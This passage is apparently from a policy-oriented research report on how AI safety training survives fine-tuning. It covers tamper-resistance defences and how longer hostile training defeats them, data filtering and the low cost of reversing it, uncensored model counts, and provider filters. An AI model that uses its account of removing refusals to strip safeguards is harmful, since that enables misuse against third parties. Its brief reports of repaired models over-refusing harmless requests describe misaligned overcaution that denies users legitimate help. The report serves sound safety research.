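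Replay also makes models refuse more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. In a harder test, where a tenth of the training data was harmful, models repaired by replay refused 9% to 16% of such requests, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

A firm can also limit how far the weights move, which LoRA does to some extent. In Guo and colleagues' tests with 100 examples, harmful compliance ranged from 0.1% to 24.5% after LoRA, compared with 60% to 86% when they trained all the weights. With 5,000 examples, it reached up to 58.8% even with LoRA. A variant called SafeLoRA compares a safety-trained model with its unaligned version, usually the raw base model, to estimate which changes in the weights carry safety, and adjusts the firm's update to fit them. It therefore works best when a provider has published both versions.

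Vishnubhotla and colleagues found SafeLoRA's results unpredictable. On maths, the safest SafeLoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68% to 50%. Another version kept nearly all the accuracy with 3.2% harmful answers, which is a better trade-off. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, even the safest version lost ten points of accuracy and gave harmful answers slightly more often than ordinary LoRA.

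Firms can also repair a model after fine-tuning has weakened its safety training. Guo and colleagues brought harmful compliance back to zero with 10 safety examples after a 100-example fine-tune, and with 50 after a 5,000-example one. Scores on other tests mostly held up, though one model's score on a reading test fell by more than 10 points. A firm that checks only average safety could still miss serious failures. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can meet a limit on average safety loss and still get worse on a sizeable share of safety prompts. Qi and colleagues had already found that refusals weakened more for some subjects, such as fraud, than for others.

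### Add-ons that a whole model family can share

The safety add-on in *SafeGene* is the repair that most directly supports the optimistic view of concentration. Wang and colleagues began with a safety-trained model and a copy whose refusals they had weakened. They trained a small set of extra weights to make the copy answer harmful requests as the original did. The add-on is the part of those weights in the layers that reacted most strongly to harmful text. To use it on a fine-tuned model, they used 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples to adjust one number per layer, which sets how strongly the add-on acts there.

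They built one add-on for each of the five original models and used it on all four fine-tuned versions. Average task accuracy hardly changed, going from 90.06% to 90.12%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the add-on cut average harmful compliance on two test sets from 47.5% to 33.8%. Three rival repairs, including SafeLoRA, lowered it to between 36.8% and 40.6%.

The average somewhat overstates how well the add-on works. Average harmful compliance ended up below its starting level mainly because the add-on made two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and GLM-4-9B, much safer than they had originally been. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B remained slightly less safe than before fine-tuning.

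The add-on is a list of changes to particular weights, so it fits only a model with the same layers in the same shapes. Models fine-tuned from a common base can share an add-on because fine-tuning normally keeps that structure and leaves the weights fairly close to where they started. A change that restores refusals in one descendant therefore has a good chance of working in another. If building the add-on costs *F* and adjusting it costs *c* per model, repairing *n* descendants costs *F*/*n* + *c* each. A thousand firms on one base model could share the cost of a single add-on, but if they were spread over a hundred base models, they would need a hundred add-ons.

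A provider could also, in principle, train a detector and supply it with the weights, because Cao and colleagues' detector kept working after fine-tuning. It was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of request, as it had been before fine-tuning.

But each add-on works for only one exact model, not a maker's whole range. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B needed separate add-ons, and leading providers replace their models several times a year. Concentration makes repair easier, but a downstream firm still has to know about the add-on and choose to install it, whereas it was supposed to inherit refusals automatically.

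### Gaps between the experiments and real products

Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published, the largest model in these experiments has 32 billion weights, and most have fewer than 10 billion. OpenAI's larger open-weight model has 117 billion. Larger models may lose more or less of their tendency to refuse. Cao and colleagues' 32-billion-weight model lost less than most of the smaller ones, but one model isn't enough to show a trend.

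The test questions are fixed lists, mostly in English and asked one at a time. They don't cover users who rephrase a request after a refusal, or agents that can take actions. The choice of list can also reverse the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths looked safer than the original on one list and less safe on another. The lists can also overstate the danger. A film-review classifier inside a company's software may never receive a request for help with a crime, because users can't type one into it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety questions in the format the product uses.

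Finally, these experiments test the model without the input and output filters that a provider or a careful downstream firm might add. They show how much of a built-in control survives fine-tuning, but a filter could still catch some of the harmful answers. This matters most for hosted models, where the provider can also screen the training data that customers upload.

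## How well safeguards in downloadable models resist deliberate removal

A firm that fine-tunes a model to sort customer complaints would usually prefer the model to keep refusing harmful requests. Other people want to remove those refusals, and they can keep training an open-weight model until they succeed or give up. Researchers have proposed many defences that a developer can build into the weights before release, but most stop working under longer training. Leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data has worked better, although it suits fewer kinds of harm and people can undo it too.

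### The maker moves first

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe how timing puts a model's maker at a disadvantage. The maker has to finish its defence before publishing the weights and can't adjust it afterwards. An attacker can download and study the weights before deciding how to train the model and for how long. Working on the defence for longer doesn't solve this, because the attacker still chooses second.

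A defence that survives a fixed amount of hostile training may have survived only because the test was short. Zloczower and colleagues take this point from older research on attacks against machine-learning systems, in which Nicholas Carlini and others observed that few realistic attackers could run 100 rounds of optimisation but not 1,000. An attack also needs to succeed only once, because a person who removes a model's safeguards can upload the result for everyone else to download without doing any training.

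### Early claims and a re-evaluation

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates attacks during safety training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards would survive them. The paper reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. It presented TAR as the first method to withstand rigorous testing and concluded that the problem was tractable. RepNoise, another method from 2024, is designed to turn a model's internal response to harmful text into random noise, leaving little for later training to build on.

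Both claims proved fragile. As Zloczower and colleagues recount, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and others repeated the tests of TAR and RepNoise and found that small changes, even a different set of random numbers, could overturn the original conclusions. (This is a separate study from the 2023 one on harmless training data.)

The same gap between inventors' results and outsiders' results appears across the field. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but the best defences applied after pre-training last only several hundred training steps when other researchers test them. The few that last longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that fine-tuning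 on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose its knowledge of a topic.

### Blocking harmful training, or making it ruin the model

After Qi and Wei's results, it was still possible that a carefully built defence would last. Zloczower and colleagues therefore asked what happens when a defence works as intended in its usual test but the attacker continues the attack. They first surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later.

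A useful attack has to produce a model that fulfils harmful requests and is still competent. Twelve of the fifteen defences are mainly designed to make harmful training ineffective, so that the model keeps refusing, a strategy Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. The other three use self-destruction, in which harmful training may succeed but is meant to ruin the model's general ability.

All fifteen build on ordinary safety training, and what they add to it follows one of four templates:

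- Some defences train the model to keep refusing when its weights or internal states change slightly, up to a fixed limit.
- Some strip useful structure from the model's internal response to harmful text, as RepNoise does.
- Some simulate a short attack during training and penalise the maker's model for what the attack would produce, as TAR does.
- Some tie harmful skill to general skill. One of these, SDD, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so that anyone who later trains it to give real answers should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

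The template with a simulated attack has the most general formula:

L_def(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

Here θ denotes the model's weights, and L_align(θ) is the ordinary safety-training loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones well. SimAttack is the simulated attack, and θ′ denotes the weights it would produce. R(θ′) is a penalty on the attacked model, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts. Training adjusts θ to minimize the total, L_def(θ).

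The defence is anchoring if R is high when the attacked model complies with harmful requests, and self-destruction if R is high when the model still does well on harmless tasks. CTRAP, an example of self-destruction, trains the attacked model to give a fixed error message in ordinary conversation.

Such a defence should fail against longer attacks, because the formula covers only the weights that a short simulated attack, sometimes of a single step, would produce. The other templates have similar limits. They protect the model only against changes up to a certain size, or rely on internal states and connections that existed at release, which further training can alter.

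### Six defences under longer training

To test this prediction, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences separately to each of four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They put every defended model through the same hostile fine-tuning at three strengths, for a total of 72 runs, and did the same to the undefended originals. They did not tailor the attack to any defence.

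At 21 points in each run, the model answered 1,000 harmful requests, and an automatic grader called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 (no useful help with the harmful request) to 1 (as useful as possible). Unlike a harmful compliance rate, the average score reflects how much help the answers give as well as how many of them help, so an average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers were fully useful or that all of them were moderately useful.

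In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, though the smallest rise, 0.022, was very small. The average rise was 0.372 and the largest was 0.520. The comparison with undefended models is more informative than the count of runs. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest strength, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. The defences also did little to delay the rise, which in most runs happened over about the same stretch of training as it did without a defence.

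Successful attacks did not always make the model less capable. Vaccine is an anchoring defence that trains a model to refuse while its internal states are disturbed. At the highest strength, the harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B with this defence rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its average accuracy on four sets of general questions rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

One defence, VAA, held on one model. It gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model handles worst, and it kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout attacks of all three strengths. But the defended Zephyr was much weaker from the start. It answered 42.5% of the general questions correctly at release and 37.8% after the strongest attack, while the undefended version answered 66.4% correctly at release. Few makers would publish a model that had lost so much ability. VAA also made almost no difference to the final harmfulness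 of Llama-3.1.

In some other runs, the model became more harmful but also less capable. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, which is close to guessing, so an attacker would have little use for that model. CTRAP is meant to cause this kind of collapse but did so less well on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%.

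Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, with one set of harmful examples, and tested no defence of the RepNoise type. Even VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer attack than they ran. Their attack was fixed and ignored how each defence works, so an attacker who adapted to the defence would probably do better. They did not attack much larger models, and the results may not carry over to them.

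### Hidden and absent abilities

These defences try to keep people from using an unwanted ability the model already has, a difficulty that better engineering may not remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that pre-training gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training mainly makes them usable. Once present, an ability is extremely hard to remove. Refusal training leaves it in place, so removing the refusals doesn't require teaching the model anything new, and a short period of training can be enough.

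If filtering the pre-training data has kept a model from learning a subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject, which should take more training and requires suitable material.

Training a model on text unrelated to biology can help show whether its knowledge of biology is hidden or absent. If the model regains the knowledge, it must have been there all along. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that this happened quickly in models defended by circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a chosen topic, but not in models that had never seen the biology text. This also means that ordinary fine-tuning does not accidentally weaken the safeguard when the knowledge is absent.

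### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models were trained on unfiltered text, and others on text filtered to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. To measure that knowledge safely, they used multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology.

The filter first checked every document against a list of specialist terms. The strictest version removed any document containing at least two of them, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main part of pre-training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In the final phase, a less strict version used a small trained model to check the flagged documents and removed 4.96% of them. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The second check used less than 1% of the computing power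 that went into training the model.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, in which a model can't compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. But such tests could miss some damage from removing a twelfth of the documents, and the models were already weaker than other open-weight models of the same size.

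O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pre-training. They left TAR, which they considered expensive and delicate, out of the comparison. In earlier tests, TAR had also resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

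Ten thousand training steps is still not much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse this safeguard costs less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data.

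An attacker's main obstacle may be getting the data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless biology collection and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Dangerous material could be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be, so this protection is plausible but untested.

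### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without its summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Filtering therefore protects less when the information is easy to find, because an AI product that searches the web could find it itself.

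O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who has such a search tool could read the results themselves, in which case the model adds little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search for information in their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly on large models.

Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied text, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection. However, circuit breaking relies on changes that fine-tuning can reverse. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the text, all the defences failed.

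Besides filtering the training data, O'Brien and colleagues tried adding deliberately false biology to the last phase of training. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the models learned enough about the subject's style from the false texts to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

Filtering training data also suits only some dangers. It seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for tendencies such as toxicity, perhaps because models learn the two differently. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that never sees those documents probably won't work the facts out. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, doesn't depend on precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these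 models did not consistently resist better than unfiltered ones. Much of what refusal training covers, such as harassment or simple fraud, doesn't depend on precise knowledge either, so a developer can't replace those refusals by removing a few specialised topics from the training data.

### Stronger filters and harder tests in 2026

Rathi and Radford later tried to make filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a few revealing sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents weakened the model much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing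 power. The token-filtered model lost a little ability in biology, which is closely related to medicine, but they detected no loss in more distant subjects.

Token filtering also made refusals easier to teach. After the same refusal training, the model trained on token-filtered data refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered other questions normally. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

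How well filtering resisted deliberate retraining depended heavily on the type of filter. In Rathi and Radford's tests at 1.8 billion weights, token filtering took 13 times as many tokens to undo as a standard unlearning method, while document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered documents, but found a much larger advantage over later defences. The two studies differ in subject, model size and the defence they compared with filtering. Rathi and Radford measured recovery by how well a model predicts medical text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used its answers to test questions.

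Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. At regular intervals during pre-training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. They then measured how much medical text each finished model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives these amounts as multiples of what document filtering alone required.

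| Model size (weights) | Document filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.4 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 1.5 | 2.2 | 20.4 |

Suppression helped more as the models grew and did little harm to general ability, whereas unlearning after pre-training helped by about the same small amount at every size. But even with suppression, the largest model needed only 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up. With filtering alone, it needed 0.10 million, thousands of times less than O'Brien and colleagues used. On medical exam questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

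Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins, especially the larger models, but stayed about as good with other proteins. Further training on the removed data restored almost all of the lost ability and cost at most about $80 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective at lowering the ability, but that an attacker with modest resources and the relevant data can undo it.

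Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery. In a short test on the Deep Ignorance models, they also made the filtered model's advantage disappear or reverse. The test covered far less training than the original 10,000 steps, so the advantage might return in a longer test, but the result is a good reason not to treat those 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

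The experiments suggest that filtering usually lasts longer than unlearning, and that filtering with suppression may last longer still. For an attacker who already has good data, the computing needed to remove any of them is not expensive at the sizes tested so far.

### Who has to choose to filter

A firm that downloads a finished model can add refusals, an output filter or a round of unlearning, but it can't remove documents from the data the model was pre-trained on. To get a model pre-trained on filtered data, it would have to find a developer that had already made one or pre-train its own, which few firms can afford.

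Concentration therefore reduces the number of organisations that have to decide to filter. If three makers supply nearly all capable open-weight models, only those three need to do so. That number matters more than the average rate of filtering across the market, because a person who wants a dangerous ability will look for a model that still has it. If each maker independently has an 80% chance of filtering, the chance that all of them filter is about 51% (0.8³) with three makers and about 7% (0.8¹²) with twelve.

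The real odds depend on factors this calculation leaves out. Makers copy one another, and a law or an industry standard could make all twelve filter. In a concentrated market, a single large maker can still prevent universal filtering by declining to do so. Unfiltered models that people have already downloaded also remain available, whatever the makers decide later.

Current practice is uneven even among the most popular makers. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, though some of those described doing so only after pre-training. None mentioned training to resist tampering, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published tests of what hostile fine-tuning could do. Alibaba gave safe data selection between one and three sentences for Qwen3, and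 DeepSeek did not mention it for R1. Both were gaining download share in 2025, so their choices matter more than most. A maker may, however, filter data without reporting it.

Even developers that filter training data may do it poorly. Casper and colleagues cite a test that found the filtering in gpt-oss ineffective. Outsiders have trouble judging such efforts because the leading developers that mention filtering don't publish exactly what they removed or how they checked the result.

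Concentration does little to make filters work better. How long a filter lasts depends on what the maker removed, how precisely, and what an attacker can put back, and none of these depends on the number of competitors. A maker also doesn't need a dominant position to afford filtering, since checking the documents cost O'Brien and colleagues very little compared with training. Concentration might help indirectly if it led to larger models, because filtering reduces the unwanted ability more in larger models. It is less clear whether the ability is also harder to restore in them. Restoring it took more resources in the larger of Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, but in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments the amount of text needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly as models grew.

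## What happens to safeguards in models that people modify and share

Experiments show that people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, but not how many people do. Several researchers have searched Hugging Face and found thousands of "uncensored" models, meaning models whose refusals someone deliberately removed. These are well under 1% of the models on the site, and nobody knows what share of model use they account for.

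### Counting uncensored models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the most recent count of such models. The firm searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate models from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

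The remainder included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, which other people had compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers. No person checked GPT-5's sorting, so the error rate is unknown. The search would also miss any model whose description doesn't indicate that its safeguards are gone.

At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. In late 2025 someone released a program that automates the work, and output then rose from about 89 new models a month to about 338. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the copies.

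10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or for writing malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. Few applications seem popular. Together they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), or roughly seven each. Some may have no users, since anyone can publish code there.

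### Why copies outlast the original

A repackaged copy is a complete model stored as a separate file under someone else's account, so it still works if the original's maker or the hosting site deletes the original. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies per original. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while other producers' models averaged about two.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of the models without safeguards it identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other hosting sites. Even if every site deleted its copies, anyone who had already downloaded a model could upload it again.

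### How uncensored models behave

A model described as never refusing may still refuse. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) identified 8,608 apparently uncensored models on Hugging Face and tested 20 of them on 50 harmful requests. On average, these 20 complied with 80.0% of the requests, while five unmodified models complied with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades for compliance almost always matched Sokhansanj's on a sample of 300.

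The size of the gap depends on a comparison group of only five unmodified models. One complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some requests, such as one for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, are sensitive mainly in China, and many people elsewhere would not consider them harmful. But the gap was also large for plainly harmful requests, including those for online fraud scripts. Unmodified models complied with almost none of these, and modified models complied with more than 75%.

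A model's refusal rate at release seems to do little to predict how well its refusals survive modification. The unmodified Qwen models refused more often than the unmodified Llama model, yet uncensored Qwen models were among the most compliant and uncensored Llama models among the least. Larger models did not keep their refusals any better than smaller ones. With only 20 models, this is weak evidence about any one family.

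### What the counts are a share of

Sokhansanj's 8,608 models were about 0.4% of the more than two million on the site. 10a Labs' 3,471 originals were about 0.2% of the 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, or 0.6% with the repackaged copies included. That total is from 2025 and the site kept growing, so the true shares in March 2026 were probably lower.

These are shares of models, many of which hardly anyone downloads, so download counts are a somewhat better measure of how much models are used. The uncensored models Sokhansanj counted had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model with its safeguards intact. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads across all kinds of models up to August 2025, so uncensored models would account for roughly 2% of downloads.

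That 2% is a rough estimate. Unlike Longpre and colleagues' total, Sokhansanj's figures include repeat downloads by the same user on the same day, which inflates the share. But text generators made up only about a fifth of all downloads in 2025, so the uncensored share of text-generator downloads could be several times higher.

The counts also depend on definitions. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 models without safeguards, but they included raw base models. The most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is a raw base model from Mistral, and nobody removed safeguards from it. The three studies also searched much of the same site, so adding their totals together would be a mistake.

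None of these figures measures harm. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported that it is hard to get a full picture of how people use models that run on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues find that criminal misuse of AI-generated content is well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe it is are limited. Even a small share of use could do serious damage.

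### Ordinary derivative models

Most people who publish a fine-tuned model are not trying to remove its safeguards. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, also studied what happens to safeguards in these models. In January 2026 they collected 2,688 derivatives of four popular small models, each with one to two billion weights. They then used an automated judge to review the documentation of the 1,298 whose descriptions contained common terms for fine-tuning or safety.

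The documentation described the model's task in 1,067 cases but mentioned safety in only 147, or 11% of the derivatives whose documentation was read and 5% of all derivatives. For a larger Llama model with eight billion weights, the share of all derivatives was 10%. Even these figures overstate how many makers tried to keep a model safe, because they include notes saying that someone had removed the refusals. A model can keep its safeguards even if its documentation doesn't mention them, but a firm choosing among these models would usually have to test for them itself.

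Han and Takahashi tested eleven derivatives of two of the small models. The table shows the difference between each derivative's average harmful compliance rate across five sets of tests and that of its family's standard safety-trained model.

| Purpose of the derivative | Family | Change in harmful compliance, in points | Documentation mentions safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, trained on content-safety data | Llama | +14.2 | Yes |
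| Using software tools | Llama | +5.7 | No |
| Writing code | Llama | +3.1 | No |
| Assessing cyber threats | Llama | +2.0 | Yes |
| Answering without refusals | Llama | +1.9 | Yes, says refusals were removed |
| Generating software commands | Llama | +1.1 | Yes |
| Step-by-step answers | Llama | −6.2 | No |
| Competitive programming | Qwen | +13.5 | No |
| Following instructions, trained on harmful data | Qwen | +2.7 | No |
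| Acting as a guardrail | Qwen | −0.5 | Yes |
| Using software tools | Qwen | −18.5 | Yes |

Eight of the eleven modified models complied with harmful requests more often than the standard model, but only three did so by more than five percentage points. The model that improved most on harmful requests refused them more often, but it also refused about 30 points more of the harmless requests. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites another audit of published models that found similarly uneven results within a single family.

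The worst result came from a model whose documentation advertises content safety. It may never have had refusal training. By one measure, its weights differ from the standard model's by 18.3%, exactly as much as the raw base model's do, so its maker probably started from the raw version. If so, the table shows two different problems: safeguards that fine-tuning weakened and safeguards that the model never inherited.

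Small differences in the table may mean little, because Han and Takahashi used three automatic graders that all agreed on only about 22% of the answers in a later test. They also chose the models for variety, so the average doesn't represent the whole site. Still, the results suggest that ordinary derivatives often keep much of their safety training, and that neither a model's purpose nor its documentation is a good guide to whether it does.

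The same study offers some support for the optimistic view of concentration. Han and Takahashi built one safety patch for each base model and applied it unchanged to the derivatives. On average, the patch cut harmful compliance by 8.5 points in the small Llama family and 3.5 in the small Qwen family, but raised refusals of harmless requests by about two points. Those refusals rose by 7.6 points in a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. Firms that use a common base model could share one repair, as with the add-on in *SafeGene*, but Han and Takahashi warn that published patches could also help people weaken the safeguards.

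### Licences and documentation along family trees

Licences, which providers might hope will restrain people where technical safeguards fail, tend to loosen as models are modified and shared. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that the licence differed in 15% of 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative. If 15% of models changed licence at every step, only 44% would still have the original licence after five steps (0.85⁵).

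A derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives have automatically generated text in their documentation. This may help explain why so few of the derivatives in Han and Takahashi's census mention safety.

Developers also drop licence restrictions when they put a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* found that they replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of these cases. The paper's prototype licence checker could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications, so carelessness probably explains many of them.

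Only 12.1% of models on Hugging Face have licences that forbid particular uses, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025). The licences of some prominent families, including Qwen, do not, so publishing an uncensored Qwen model usually breaks no licence term about use. Where restrictions exist, people often ignore them. Lin and colleagues found that web applications broke the licence terms of at least 25.5% of the open models without safeguards that they used.

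### Popular models supply both kinds

The base models whose safeguards reach the most derivatives are also the source of most uncensored models. 10a Labs' figures imply that Llama and Qwen each account for about 30% of uncensored models and copies, Google's Gemma for 10% and Mistral's models for 9%. These four families supply nearly four-fifths of the total, and their shares give an HHI concentration index of about 0.20.

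The base models used to make uncensored models change as the market does. Chinese base models accounted for 1% of new uncensored models in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes the increase mainly to how widely people use Qwen, and sees no sign of a particular preference for Chinese models.

If people remove safeguards roughly in proportion to a model's popularity, concentration has little effect on the uncensored share. A dozen equally popular base models would each have fewer uncensored versions than a few dominant ones, but the total would be about the same. To show that some makers' safeguards last better, researchers would have to compare the number of uncensored versions with the number of ordinary derivatives in each model family. Sokhansanj found that Microsoft Phi's share of uncensored models fell from 3.5% to 1.4% in 2025, and suggests that its safeguards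 may be harder to remove, but declining interest in Phi would also reduce its share.

Automation has made it easier to remove safeguards from many base models, which reduces the protection a dispersed market might offer by making people repeat the work for each one. 10a Labs found a single account that had published uncensored versions from 72 base-model families in 79 days. A dispersed market therefore doesn't look much safer in this respect, although safeguards in a concentrated market aren't durable either.

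### Repackagers and hosting sites

A few accounts supply most downloads of uncensored models, so someone other than the provider could have a way to control these models. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads and twenty had 85.8%. 10a Labs points out that a hosting site would reach many more copies by acting against a few large repackagers than by pursuing a thousand small producers.

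There is very little evidence on whether this would work. After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, one of the three largest repackagers disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, 11% of the total. It is unclear whether the site or the owner removed them. Nobody measured whether downloads of uncensored models then fell or moved to other accounts. 10a Labs believes copies are still circulating.

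If a large repackaging account were banned, others could probably replace it quickly, because repackaging is partly automated and the largest repackager already takes requests from the public. Broad bans would also affect ordinary users. Another of the three largest accounts has published more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them were uncensored copies.

It is also unclear how much people depend on repackagers. Compressed versions made up almost half of the models in Sokhansanj's data but only 10.1% of the downloads. The true share is probably higher, because models without a compression label counted as uncompressed, and the largest repackager alone had 21.5% of all downloads.

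The catalogues that developers use may matter more than the files on Hugging Face. In 10a Labs' sample, 43% of the applications' documentation mentioned a popular program for running models at home, which has its own catalogue, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. One uncensored family was used in 30% of the applications, largely because that catalogue offers it by default. New applications also began to multiply in mid-2025, as the catalogue matured and several months before the surge in new uncensored models. This suggests that convenience affects use more than the number of models available does. Removing a model from the catalogue might therefore reduce its use even if copies survived elsewhere, though no one has tested this.

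Hosting sites have different policies on uncensored models. Hugging Face does not screen for them in advance and acts only when users report them, according to Lin and colleagues. Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to them on ModelScope, but gives no figures on the effect.

Commercial services that run models for customers may be easier to control. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025, though low demand could explain this just as well as policy could. At least one other company sees a market for such models, since it commissioned one and sells access to it. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of that model on Hugging Face.

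## Controls that providers keep on their own servers

Fine-tuning a hosted model doesn't remove provider-side controls such as filters, monitoring and account suspension, and the provider can improve them for everyone at once. These controls are therefore probably the best argument that concentration helps safety. But a provider can act only on what it notices, and it often knows little about the products its customers build.

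### How a request travels

Suppose a company sells a chemistry tutor that runs on a hosted model. When a student types a question, the company's software adds instructions, such as to keep to the school syllabus. It then sends the whole text to the provider with a key that identifies the company's account. The provider can tell which company sent the request, but not which student. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but doesn't require, that customers add a safety identifier, a code that stands for one user without revealing a name or email address.

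An input filter checks the request before it reaches the model. Microsoft runs one on Foundry, a cloud service that rents out models from several makers. The filter rates text for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, each on a four-step scale from safe to high. By default, it blocks anything rated medium or high and returns an error. Optional filters look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful material past a model or its filters.

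If the request passes, the model answers or refuses, depending on its safety training. An output filter then checks the answer for the same four kinds of content, so the student may get an error even when the model answered. OpenAI sometimes holds back an answer while it runs extra checks, and if the answer fails them, the user sees none of it.

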